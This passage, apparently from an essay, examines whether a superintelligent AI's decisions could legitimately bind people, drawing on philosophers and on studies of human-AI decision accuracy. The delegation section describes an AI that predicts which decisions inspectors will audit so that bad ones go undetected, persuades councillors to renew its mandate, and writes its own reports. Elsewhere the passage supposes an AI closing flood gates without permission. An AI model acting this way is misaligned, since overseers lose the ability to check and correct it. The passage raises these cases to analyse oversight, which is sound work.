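Sparrow's argument also applies to a superintelligence kept as an adviser. He objects to its capacity to interfere, so an AI that only gave advice but could seize the flood gates at any time would still dominate the town. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real risk, people should reconsider doing AI research at all, though he allows that some circumstances might justify becoming an AI's pet. A program that can only forecast floods is different, because the residents can contest the council's use of it.

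### Decisions that people can follow

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Suppose the AI allocates houses on the hill by a method that gives everyone's interests equal weight but that no resident can follow. One family gets a view of the valley and another gets a plot beside the sewage works. The second family cannot tell whether the AI treated it as an equal, so the allocation fails Christiano's test even if it was fair.

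*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) uses a similar idea to argue that people subject to power are owed explanations. In Lazar's terms, which Stone and Mittelstadt adopt, justifying a decision's content covers only what power is for, not how the powerful use it or who may use it. If the council tells a family that their street must move because it will flood, it has justified the order. To explain the order, the council would also have to show which rule put that street first, what evidence it used, whether similar streets were treated the same way, and who approved the list.

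Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to appoint 100 litter constables at random. The system notifies each one and keeps no record. The next day a stranger tells you to pick up litter you didn't drop, and says she is a constable. She may be telling the truth, but neither you nor anyone nearby can check. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

He doesn't think everyone needs to understand the mathematics of an AI model. Officials owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, and their explanations should let a reasonably competent citizen work out whether someone has a right to the power they hold and is using it properly. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. A lawsuit revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, which the government had no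 right to do. People could discover this without understanding every line of code.

One objection is that patients would rather have a treatment that works better than one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually share their doctors' aims and have good reason to trust them. Public decisions often lack these safeguards. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts he will be rearrested, nobody can find out what he would have done if released. The flood forecast can be tested, like the medical treatment, but the allocation of houses is more like the bail decision.

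Lazar thinks the community loses something when a decision is opaque, even if it turns out well. He compares the community to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do very well. Someone who made the same choices and understood why they were good would be more in charge of her own life.

Advice can raise some of these problems too. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, counts changing someone's beliefs as a way of having power over them, and notes that small effects on many people can add up. In an evenly divided electorate, an adviser that moved each voter by a fraction of a per cent could decide the result. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider whether letting experts choose an AI's values wrongs people. They think critics should focus on illegitimate coercion instead of illegitimate authority,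 but the critics would first have to show that an AI's values can coerce its users. That would be hard to show for an adviser people can ignore, though the residents could still reasonably want to know who chose its values.

### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Rost's April 2026 preprint combines many of these concerns into six tests for giving an artificial system a role in government. He applies them to an imagined superintelligence with authority over one limited field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Humans can suspend or dissolve it and must renew its mandate periodically. He assumes it is at least trying to do its job.

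| Test | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible account of its right to decide, with reasons citizens can assess | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to overseers, and sanctions for poor decisions | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Human power to correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix |
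| Non-domination | Effective means for citizens to contest and control its conduct | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Authority only over what lower levels of government can't handle | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | A government that keeps working if the system breaks down | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

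Rost calls four of the failures structural because they come from the gap in ability and would appear however engineers built the system. Subsidiarity fails because the limits on the system would weaken. Legislatures would give it new tasks because it did the old ones well, it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards, and the boundary of its field would be vague. Independent courts could, however, enforce the limits. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system, a problem that several AIs checking each other might solve.

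The two failures that need new theory are harder. An AI's reasoning might be opaque, meaning people lack the tools to read it, or incomprehensible, meaning they couldn't follow it even with full access. A 200-page court judgement is difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it. Rost thinks nobody knows what it would mean to justify a decision to people who could never follow the reasons. Non-domination raises a similar problem. When a human institution dominates people, they can reform it or replace its officials, but no reform would remove a permanent gap in ability between people and an AI.

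He also expects the checks to fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its head and eventually appoint someone else. If they couldn't judge the bank's performance at all, none of these checks would work properly.

Rost's standard is very demanding, since a proposal must pass all six of his tests and he admits that existing institutions don't do so perfectly. His result also depends on how much of the AI's reasoning people could follow. He accepts that if the reasoning is merely opaque, the legitimacy problem becomes a technical one. People can often check a proof they could never have found, so an AI might reach a conclusion in a way nobody understands and still produce an argument people can follow, at least on a question like how to design a levee.

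### Courts, central banks and power on loan

Courts and central banks also give orders on the basis of expertise that most people lack. Caplan points out that a majority bosses people around just as much as a panel of economists with the power to review laws would. Estlund replies, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that he has never ruled out legitimate bosses and only denies that "because I know best" is enough to make someone one.

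A central bank's claim to authority rests on more than better judgement. The legislature gave it a limited task, and can question its governor or change its mandate. Judges also get their powers from the law. So Estlund's argument doesn't count against either institution, although people who care about non-domination may still object to them. Rost cites critics who think the European Commission, an unelected body with many formal checks on it, still faces too little political opposition.

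The same reasoning could allow some binding AI decisions. Suppose the town votes 6,000 to 4,000 to let the AI operate the flood gates for two years, and keeps the power to end the arrangement at any time. The AI's right to operate them would come from the vote. The 4,000 who voted against would be like taxpayers who lose a vote on a tax, and Estlund thinks even a somewhat unjust tax can bind them if the procedure was good. Lazar also bases the right to govern on democratic authorisation that people can withdraw.

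*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* is stricter. It also bases legitimacy on conditional authorisation, but argues that authorisation would become unconditional once a superintelligence influenced political decisions. It accepts AI-assisted summaries of the collective will as a way for people to understand themselves, but argues that making the summaries binding would be "profoundly disempowering".

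That seems too strong for flood gates, but people do need to be able to take their power back in practice. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the office worked because the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, who could punish him for staying on. If the town renews its arrangement for twenty years and no longer employs anyone who can work the gates, it will find its right to dismiss the AI hard to use.

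### The children on the flood plain

The argument so far has treated the residents as adults who take risks with their own lives, but some of them have children. With a 1 in 50 chance of a ruinous flood each year, a child born on the flood plain today has about a 30% chance of experiencing one before she turns eighteen. Her parents may accept that risk for themselves, but she has had no say in it.

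Estlund's argument doesn't give parents an unlimited right to refuse good advice when refusing harms a child. The danger to the children is a reason for someone with authority, such as a court, to step in. The AI's forecast is good evidence of that danger, but it doesn't give the AI the authority to step in itself.

Estlund even thinks people can sometimes be under an authority they have refused. Suppose you owe me a great deal of help and wrongly refuse to work under my direction while I clean my garage. He argues that you may still be obliged to do as I ask, because you would have agreed if you had acted rightly. He calls this normative consent. It gives me no right to force you, and *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* denies that it can establish political authority. If Estlund is right, parents who wrongly reject a fair public evacuation scheme may have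 a duty to obey it. Removing their children by force would need a further justification, which the need to protect the children could provide.

The case is much harder if the council and the courts refuse to act. Lazar allows that a good enough end can outweigh the objections to unauthorised power, but only if nothing less objectionable would achieve a comparable result. Even then he thinks a wrong remains. The town could instead install sirens, move the school uphill, or offer families with young children the first houses on the hill. If it did none of these and the water was rising, an AI that closed the flood gates without permission might act rightly. But it would gain no lasting authority, just as a passer-by gains none by dragging a resident out of a flooding house.

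Anyone who wants AI to remain an adviser has to accept that legitimate institutions will sometimes be too slow or too stubborn, and that children may die in a flood the AI predicted. Such deaths already happen when institutions ignore good engineers. Limiting AI to advice becomes harder to defend as its forecasts improve, because more of the deaths will be preventable.

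## The case that binding AI decisions can be legitimate

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how one party's decisions can rightly bind another. He thought an authority could be legitimate if it did its subjects a service, by helping them do what they already had reason to do. He wrote about people and governments, but the account is easy to extend to a machine. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify someone in subjecting his will to another's. His answer, which he called the service conception, has four main parts:

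- Dependence thesis: an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it orders.
- Normal justification thesis: the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would probably act better on the reasons that apply to you if you accepted their orders as binding than if you tried to follow those reasons directly.
- Pre-emption thesis: a legitimate order replaces some of your own reasons instead of joining them on the scales.
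- Independence condition: the authority covers only matters on which it is better for you to get the right answer than to decide for yourself.

Suppose the flood-plain town's AI orders everyone in the low streets to leave by six o'clock because the river will reach their doorsteps at eight. The AI is relying on a reason the residents already had, as the dependence thesis requires. It would violate the thesis if it gave the order because a developer wanted the land. Raz does let an authority consider other things, such as its own administrative needs, as long as it acts mainly for reasons its subjects have (Placani 2021, *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*). So the AI could choose six instead of seven because the bus drivers' shifts end at seven.

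Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates the normal justification thesis with a patient who knows nothing about medicine. He will get better treatment by following his doctor's orders than by choosing for himself, so under the thesis the doctor has authority over him about medicine. A less informed person can also have authority. A sick doctor who knows slightly more than his own physician may still do better by obeying her, because he is too upset about his illness to judge it well.

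An authority can also pass the test by coordinating people. Suppose the town has 4,000 cars and two roads out, each of which carries up to 1,000 cars an hour. If everyone takes the shorter road, the last car leaves after four hours. If the AI assigns half the streets to each road, the last car leaves after two. No resident could achieve this alone, no matter how well she understood the river.

Pre-emption is the strangest of the four. An order from a legitimate authority gives people a reason to do as it says, and also a reason not to act on at least some of their reasons for doing something else. Raz calls the second kind an exclusionary reason. Hershovitz gives the example of a baseball commissioner who supports the Milwaukee Brewers. His job gives him a reason not to act on his fondness for the team, although he may still think about it. Similarly, a resident whom the AI has sent to the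 longer road may still believe that the other one is quicker, and may complain to the newspaper afterwards, but she shouldn't take the other road for that reason.

The independence condition rules out authority over some decisions that an expert would make better. If an AI could halve the divorce rate by choosing people's spouses, many people would still think it more important to choose for themselves.

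Raz's account does not limit authority to matters of fact, because the reasons it concerns include moral reasons and apply to people whether or not they know about them. So if Bentham's Bulldog is right that an AI could come to know moral truths people have missed, it might pass the normal justification test on moral questions too. Any case against letting it rule would then have to rest on the independence condition or on further conditions on legitimacy.

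### Authority over some people, about some things

On Raz's account, how far an authority binds someone depends on the person and the subject. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) repeats his example of a pharmacologist, who has no reason to defer to the law about which drugs are safe to take because she knows more about that than legislators do. She should still defer to it about things she doesn't know. Likewise, a retired hydrologist in the town might not be bound by the AI's decisions about how far from the river it is safe to build, even though her neighbours are. On the night of the flood, she would still have to take the road it assigned her, like everyone else.

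Under the same approach, an AI could have authority to operate the flood gates but not to clear the flood plain. Its forecasting skill is directly relevant to when the gates should close, how high new floors should be and when people must evacuate ahead of a flood, but not to whether living by the river is worth a 45% chance of a ruinous flood over thirty years. For most people, choosing where to spend their lives is closer to choosing a spouse than to choosing medicine, and the residents who are attached to the area already know the risk.

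The case of the mistaken residents is less clear. They want safety and are wrong about the risk, so they might well do better by obeying an order to move. But telling them the true figure would give them most of the same benefit and leave the decision with them.

Under Raz's theory, two neighbours could receive the same order and only one of them have a duty to obey it. Laws can't easily allow for this, because they have to be simple enough for everyone to follow. An AI could send each of 10,000 people a different order. That would fit the theory better than any statute does, but residents would find it much harder to tell whether the AI was treating them as equals.

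Raz himself concedes, as Placani points out, that the value of getting a matter right and the value of deciding it oneself may be impossible to compare, and that it is then "undetermined" whether the person is under authority. The woman who keeps her riverside house partly for her mother's memory could easily be in this position. If she is, the AI shouldn't order her out for her own good, because whoever claims a right to command should have to show that they have it.

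### Why not just give the order a lot of weight?

In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma (2007) doubts that people normally need to let anyone's judgement replace their own. He argues that if a patient can benefit from her doctor's knowledge by giving his opinion great weight, she has no reason to also give up her right to decide. He notes that many people with cancer or AIDS check their doctors' advice against recent research, and thinks this is sensible because a general practitioner can't keep up with every field.

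One of Raz's two replies is that weighing an order against your own reasons counts some of them twice. Suppose the AI tells a resident to leave her house, and has already taken the sandbags outside it into account. If she then weighs the sandbags against the order, she counts them a second time.

His other reply is about track records. Suppose the AI and a resident face the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The AI would get 950 right, she would get 700 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree 320 times, and the AI will be right in 285 of those cases. If she always obeys the AI, she gets 950 right. If she gives its view extra weight but still overrules it in a quarter of the disagreements, and she is no more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, her score falls to about 888.

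Quigley objects that Raz assumes the person deciding has no other relevant information. Suppose that in 20 of the 320 disagreements she has seen something the AI hasn't, such as a tree across the road, and that she is right in 16 of them. If she overrules the AI only in those 20, she gets 962 right, which is better than always obeying. But she has to recognise those cases, and if she mistakes another 40 ordinary disagreements for cases like these, she gets only about 927 right, which is worse than always obeying.

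Himma accepts that pre-emption can be rational when the gap in competence is large and the person knows it. A patient who knows she can't judge her doctor's advice may do herself serious harm by second-guessing it. He thinks such cases aren't normal, though he calls this an empirical question. With a very capable AI, they could become normal, at least for questions like when to close the gates. So his objection to Raz weakens as machines improve, provided people can tell how good the machines are.

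### A habit of obeying

The tree across the road is an example of what Quigley calls accidental expertise, where someone with no general knowledge of a subject happens to know a fact that makes a particular order wrong. In one of his cases, a government has sensibly restricted travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman's sick relative lives a few streets away, across a district boundary, and isn't getting proper care. She knows less about epidemics than the government does, but she can see that it had no particular reason to keep her from reaching her relative.

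Raz allows people to disobey an order that is so clearly wrong that they can tell without thinking. He doesn't want them to look for errors that only an expert could find, because they would do that badly. Quigley says this leaves out the cases in between, which he calls suspicious. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said masks should be saved for medical staff but wouldn't help the general public. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had no medical credentials, pointed out in March 2020 that this made little sense. Such a case calls for thought, but if a person must first decide whether the order binds her, she can't know in advance which reasons she may use.

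Quigley would replace pre-emption with a habit of obeying. A commuter normally drives the same way to work without thinking, but if he hears about roadworks he stops and considers the alternatives. Likewise, someone who habitually obeys can weigh any reason once something unusual has made him think. He may still decide to defer, and Quigley suggests people could allow for their own bias by disobeying only when they are, say, more than 75% sure.

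This seems a better rule than Raz's for a resident driving towards a bridge she knows has collapsed. An AI also has an advantage over a pandemic law here, because she could tell it about the bridge and get a new order within seconds. Obeying the new order would be consistent with both theories.

But the habit depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Tufekci could find the flaw in the official advice about masks because officials' public claims were inconsistent. An AI that issues orders without making any claims gives people much less to be suspicious of. Quigley accepts that a habit of obedience can become too entrenched, and an AI that was right 950 times in a row would entrench one very effectively.

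### Believing it and obeying it

Whether to believe an AI and whether to obey it are separate questions. For example, a resident may fully believe an AI's forecast and still have no duty to leave.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) is about belief. Lange accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities on what is true, but he rejects the view that their outputs should replace a user's own evidence. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis ends up without medical reasons for what she believes. Users may also assume that a system with a good record has already considered whatever they know. With a human expert they might notice hesitation or a bad argument, but many AI systems give no such signs when they are wrong.

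Lange would have users treat the output as one strong piece of evidence among others. They should hold back from deferring, or reconsider, in four situations:

- The question is outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

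In all other cases they should defer. This is closer to pre-emption than it sounds, because a user who meets none of these conditions ends up believing the AI's answer. The last condition would cover the resident who has seen the fallen tree, but it is hard to apply to an opaque system. If she can't find out whether the AI had information about her sandbags, she can't tell whether considering them herself adds evidence or counts it twice.

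Lange makes a good case against replacing one's own judgement about what is true, but it doesn't carry over to every kind of action. Nobody suffers when one resident forms her own view of which road is quicker, but if 4,000 drivers each act on their own view, they may all end up on the same road. Raz's theory allows people to follow the order and keep their opinion, since he thinks the law governs what people do and not what they think. A town where people did this would also have more residents able to notice when the AI had gone wrong.

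### Standing to give orders

The philosopher Stephen Darwall's objection would apply even if the AI never made a mistake. Practical authority over someone is the standing to demand things of her and hold her to account if she refuses. Darwall denies that one person gains this standing over another just because the other would do better by treating the first person's orders as binding. The brilliant investor in Stone and Mittelstadt's example could make his friend rich if she did everything he told her to. She might be wise to obey, but if she stopped, he couldn't complain that she had wronged him.

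Himma similarly argues that it can be reasonable for a person to accept someone as an authority even if that someone has no right to rule her. This is close to Estlund's objection to experts who think their expertise entitles them to rule, but Himma and Darwall reach it without asking which points of view are qualified.

Raz can answer that he never claimed his two tests, normal justification and independence, were always enough. Placani notes Raz's remark that other moral considerations may matter too. This answers the investor example but leaves open what else an AI would need, which is what people disagree about.

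A more useful reply is that people often have duties to each other before any authority gives an order. If a resident's refusal to leave would endanger a rescue crew, the crew can demand that she go, and the AI's order only specifies when and by which road. This argument works well for evacuations and flood gates, but it gives the AI no authority over a resident who risks only herself.

Hershovitz objects instead that Raz's main test looks only at what an authority orders and ignores how it reached the decision. This is reasonable for doctors, since a patient doesn't mind whether the doctor read the research or telephoned a colleague, so long as the treatment is right. But people object when governments make decisions in secret, even if the decisions are good. Hershovitz thinks Raz is wrong to start by separating rulers from subjects. In a good democracy people bind themselves, as a football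 team does when it chooses which tournament to enter. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, agrees that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority.

On this view, it matters greatly whether the town votes for the AI's evacuation plan or the AI imposes it. Hershovitz admits that he hasn't explained how a vote binds the people who lose it. Raz's defenders could argue that the independence condition already protects self-government, because it is one of the things people should do for themselves. But that condition is about whether getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself, and a resident who loses a vote hasn't decided for herself either. It seems better to use Raz's test to work out which jobs an AI could do well enough to deserve obedience, and to let the town decide whether to give it those jobs.

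### How would anyone know that it qualifies?

Raz adds that nobody has authority unless their subjects can know that his conditions are met. Otherwise, he says, the subjects' belief in the authority would be "haphazard". The more that depends on whether the conditions are met, the more the subjects should inquire before accepting the authority.

Placani argues that this is harder than Raz thinks, because his main test shows only that people would do better to act as if the AI were legitimate, which gives them no reason to believe that it is. As an objection about knowledge, this is unconvincing. If Raz is right that meeting his conditions makes an authority legitimate, anyone who knows that an AI meets them knows that it is legitimate. If he is wrong, the problem is the one Darwall identified.

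Her point about "right reason" is stronger. To check whether an authority helps them do what they have most reason to do, people need some idea of what that is. But they wanted an authority because they couldn't work that out, and Raz says little about how they should work it out.

For forecasts, people can avoid this problem by counting outcomes. Suppose the AI says that each of 100 rivers has a 1 in 50 chance of a ruinous flood every year. If that is right, there should be about 20 such floods over ten years, compared with about two if the true chance is 1 in 500. A resident can see the difference without understanding hydrology, although she can't use the count to judge a new version of the system that has since replaced the old one.

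Nobody can check a moral judgement by counting. This matters for Bentham's Bulldog's proposal because, under Raz's theory, even if his morally reflective AI were right about everything, it would have no authority until ordinary people could reliably know that it judged better than they did.

### Delegating a task to a machine

A body's decisions can also be binding because someone with legitimate power has delegated a task to it. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates partly because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election. A central bank's decisions take effect even when most economists think they are mistaken, because their authority comes from the legislature's mandate and doesn't depend on being right each time. The legislature can monitor how the bank uses that mandate and take it back.

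The Bank of England, for example, has controlled interest rates since 1997. The government sets its inflation target of 2%, and the governor must explain in a public letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Parliament can change the arrangement by passing another law. A town that let an AI control its flood gates could likewise set a maximum water level and require a public explanation whenever the river rose above it.

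Central bankers already know more economics than most legislators, so superior expertise alone doesn't make delegation illegitimate. Legislators can still check the bankers' work by hiring other economists and looking at the inflation rate. Delegation becomes a problem when the delegate also understands its overseers much better than they understand it.

Suppose the AI makes 600 decisions about the gates each year and 60 of them are bad. If the town's engineers recheck 30 decisions chosen at random, and always recognise a bad one, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if the AI can predict which 30 they will choose, and makes sure those are good, the same inspection has no chance of finding a bad one.

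The town could make prediction harder by rolling dice after the decisions are made. It could bring in a rival company's system to do some of the checking, although the two systems might share faults. An expiry date also helps, because the arrangement then ends unless the council renews it, and confused or busy people tend to do nothing. But an AI that knew each councillor's worries well enough could probably persuade them to renew it. None of these measures would help much if the AI wrote the reports on its own performance.

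Delegation can therefore be legitimate even when people understand much less than the AI, if the results are easy to measure and the checks don't rely on outwitting it. Water levels meet these conditions fairly well, but the council would have to ask the AI whether it was achieving "the long-term good of the town".

### Agreeing in advance

The remaining option is for people to bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did. Such an agreement is called a Ulysses contract, after his Latin name. Some patients with recurring mental illness make one while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse then.

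A resident might sign such a contract with the AI. She knows she will panic and refuse to leave when the flood comes, so she agrees now that the evacuation team may carry her out if the AI tells it to. This is the best available answer to Darwall, because she herself has given the team its standing. Hershovitz also accepts that people can bind themselves in ways that others can't bind them.

However, Hershovitz agrees with Raz that consent generally can't make an illegitimate government legitimate. Consenting to a wicked government, like promising to do something atrocious, creates no duty. The contract also binds only the person who signed it, so it gives the AI no power over her neighbours. Parents who sign for their children are relying on their authority as parents.

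The contract is hardest to apply when she protests. On the night of the evacuation, she may shout that she won't go because she can't bear to leave the house, which is the objection the contract was meant to override. Or she may shout that her sister is in the cellar. Odysseus's crew could safely ignore everything he said because they knew what would make him say it, and they had wax in their ears. An evacuation team has to listen. Somebody must then decide which kind of protest she is making, and if the AI does, it controls when her objections count.

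Before she signs, a machine that could predict her choices very well could write terms that it predicts she will accept and later regret. She could protect herself by limiting the contract. It might take effect only when the water at the bridge reaches four metres on a gauge anyone can read, let a neighbour she has named stop the team, and expire the next morning. A contract to do whatever the AI thinks best would give her none of this protection, and she couldn't know what she was agreeing to.

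## What people do with AI advice they are free to refuse

A resident who signs a Ulysses contract gives up her right to refuse because she expects to use it badly. Bentham's Bulldog expects the same of people in general, so he compares them to an amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves. Other writers worry about the opposite, that people will approve whatever the AI recommends and their right to refuse will make no practical difference. Researchers have tested both predictions.

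### When refusing helps

Suppose an engineer in the flood-plain town has to decide, for each of 100 sections of levee, whether it needs repair. She gets 70 right on her own. The AI gets 90 right, and its mistakes have nothing to do with hers. On average, the sections divide like this:

| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

The engineer and the AI disagree about 34 sections, and the AI is right about 27 of those. If the engineer always follows the AI, she gets 90 right. If she refuses its advice in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets 80. If she refuses only when the AI is wrong, she gets 97.

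Even if she refuses blindly, she keeps some of the benefit of the advice. She still does 10 points better than she would alone, and she would have to refuse every time to end up back at 70. But refusing beats always obeying only if more than half of her refusals are correct, because each correct one adds a right answer and each mistaken one removes one. (The off-switch game has a similar threshold.) She is right in only about one disagreement in five, so that is hard to achieve without some way of telling which one.

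A better AI makes it harder still to benefit from her veto. If the AI gets 99 sections out of 100 right, the two of them disagree about 30 times, and on average she is right in less than one of those cases. Using her veto perfectly would raise the score by 0.7 points, while using it on a random half of the disagreements would lower it by 14.5. These figures assume that their mistakes are unrelated. If the AI went wrong only on sections that she also gets wrong, no refusal could help.

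### Bail judges who overrule the score

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known case for trusting algorithms in pretrial decisions. They trained an algorithm on the records of past defendants in New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to hold before trial. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that, in the simulation, crime could have fallen by up to 24% without any increase in the jail population. They add that most studies of this kind assume the algorithm replaces the judge. In real courts, the judge usually sees the algorithm's score and then decides.

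Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how accuracy changed when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overruled the score. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned defendants to judges roughly at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The behavior of defendants released by lenient judges therefore suggests how similar defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved if released.

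Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This accounts for judges who overrule the score simply because they think fewer people should be in jail. A judge who overruled the score only for that reason would do as well as the algorithm in this comparison, so a judge who does worse must be picking the wrong people to release.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. But the other 10% beat the algorithm and were also fairer by the measures Angelova and colleagues used.

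The good judges had similar politics, demographics and years of experience to the others, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

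This is evidence against the view that a human with the last word will usually improve on the machine, but it doesn't show that courts should stop letting judges overrule the score. A court that recorded each judge's departures from the score could find the 10% whose departures improve on it, and perhaps teach the other judges what those judges look at, which is roughly what Angelova and colleagues suggest. The town could do the same with its engineers, and much sooner, because it can dig up a levee to see who was right.

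### People, machines and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the human made the final decision.

On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was the better of the two, and better than the human alone by 0.46 when the human was.

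In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. Refusing some of the advice on hotel reviews made people less accurate than the AI, but they still gained 14 of the 18 percentage points they would have gained by always following it.

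As AI systems improve, more tasks will become like the hotel reviews. Researchers had mostly tried two remedies, explaining the AI's answer and showing how confident it was, but neither made a significant difference on average.

However, these experiments may underestimate how well people can use AI advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and never found out how often the AI was right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust it.

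In experiments with feedback, the human-AI combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12). It did worse in experiments without feedback (by 0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained itself. In experiments with explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse (by 0.31), perhaps because a plausible explanation is persuasive and people had no way to find out whether it was good. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative because no experiment had varied only the feedback.

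If they are right, the flood-plain town should be able to use some kinds of advice much better than others. An engineer who gets the AI's forecast of tomorrow's water level can check it the next day, but a family deciding whether to move because of a 1 in 50 chance of ruin each year may wait decades to find out whether they should have believed the AI.

Forecasting experiments are slightly more encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues let 991 people consult an AI assistant while answering six questions about future events. People who used one of two strong assistants made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than those of people who used a weaker assistant that gave no numerical predictions. One of the strong assistants was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, yet it still helped. The study used GPT-4-generation models, so the size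 of the gain is out of date, but the result suggests that people can benefit from consulting an AI adviser even when it would be foolish to simply obey it.

Advice also takes time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts what the expert already thinks, and that experts spend a lot of time on contradictions. In the levee example, the AI's advice can't change the decision on 66 of the 100 sections. Wolczynski and colleagues propose advisers that learn where a particular expert is weak and advise only there. In simulations based on real data, these advisers added more value than the usual kind, and a less accurate model could be the better adviser if it was strong where the expert was weak.

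The adviser is also trained to take account of how likely the expert is to accept its advice. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid wasting a radiologist's time. But it rewards the adviser for being convincing as well as for being right, and it lets the designers, or the adviser, decide when the expert hears a second opinion.

### Doctors and a machine that cites its sources

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's language models, which can converse and cite the literature. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested such a system on 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and could then change their own answer.

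Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

The published counts allow a comparison with the levee example. The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time. In 171 cases the physician was wrong and the AI was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them. In 48 cases the physician was right and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31. Physicians therefore refused the AI's advice in 92 cases where exactly one of the two was right, and only about a third of those refusals were correct. They would have done better by always following the AI. If they had refused only when the AI was wrong, they would have been right about 94% of the time.

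They still got about 70% of the improvement they would have gotten by always following the advice, much like the people judging hotel reviews. On questions of fact, people who are free to refuse advice seem to keep most of its benefit but lose a noticeable part.

Physicians were more likely to follow the AI when they thought a cited source supported its answer, even when that answer was wrong. When the AI was right, they took its advice 77% of the time if they thought they saw support, compared with 34% if they saw none. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no supporting source.

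Relying on the citations was reasonable, because the AI was right 93% of the time when it had a supporting source, compared with 66% when it didn't. But the sample was small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they were already starting to accept the answer.

The questions were multiple-choice items from medical benchmarks, which are more clear-cut than real patients' cases. The model, Llama 4 Scout, was also far from the best available. The same system running on GPT-5 scored 93% on a larger set of questions. A stronger model leaves fewer errors for a doctor to catch, and the remaining ones are probably more plausible.

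Trials in this field are mostly small. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomised trial planned with 35 physicians in each group, enough to detect a 16-point difference in diagnostic performance. Such a trial can show whether assistance helps on average, but it gives little evidence of how often doctors give up a right answer for a wrong one, which is the harm that a right to refuse should prevent.

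### When people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The physicians showed some of it, since they abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. But someone who simply deferred to the AI would have abandoned nearly all 48 and accepted nearly all of the good advice. Chanda and colleagues note that the physicians did neither. They trusted the AI both too little and too much in the same session, so both worries raised at the start applied to the same people.

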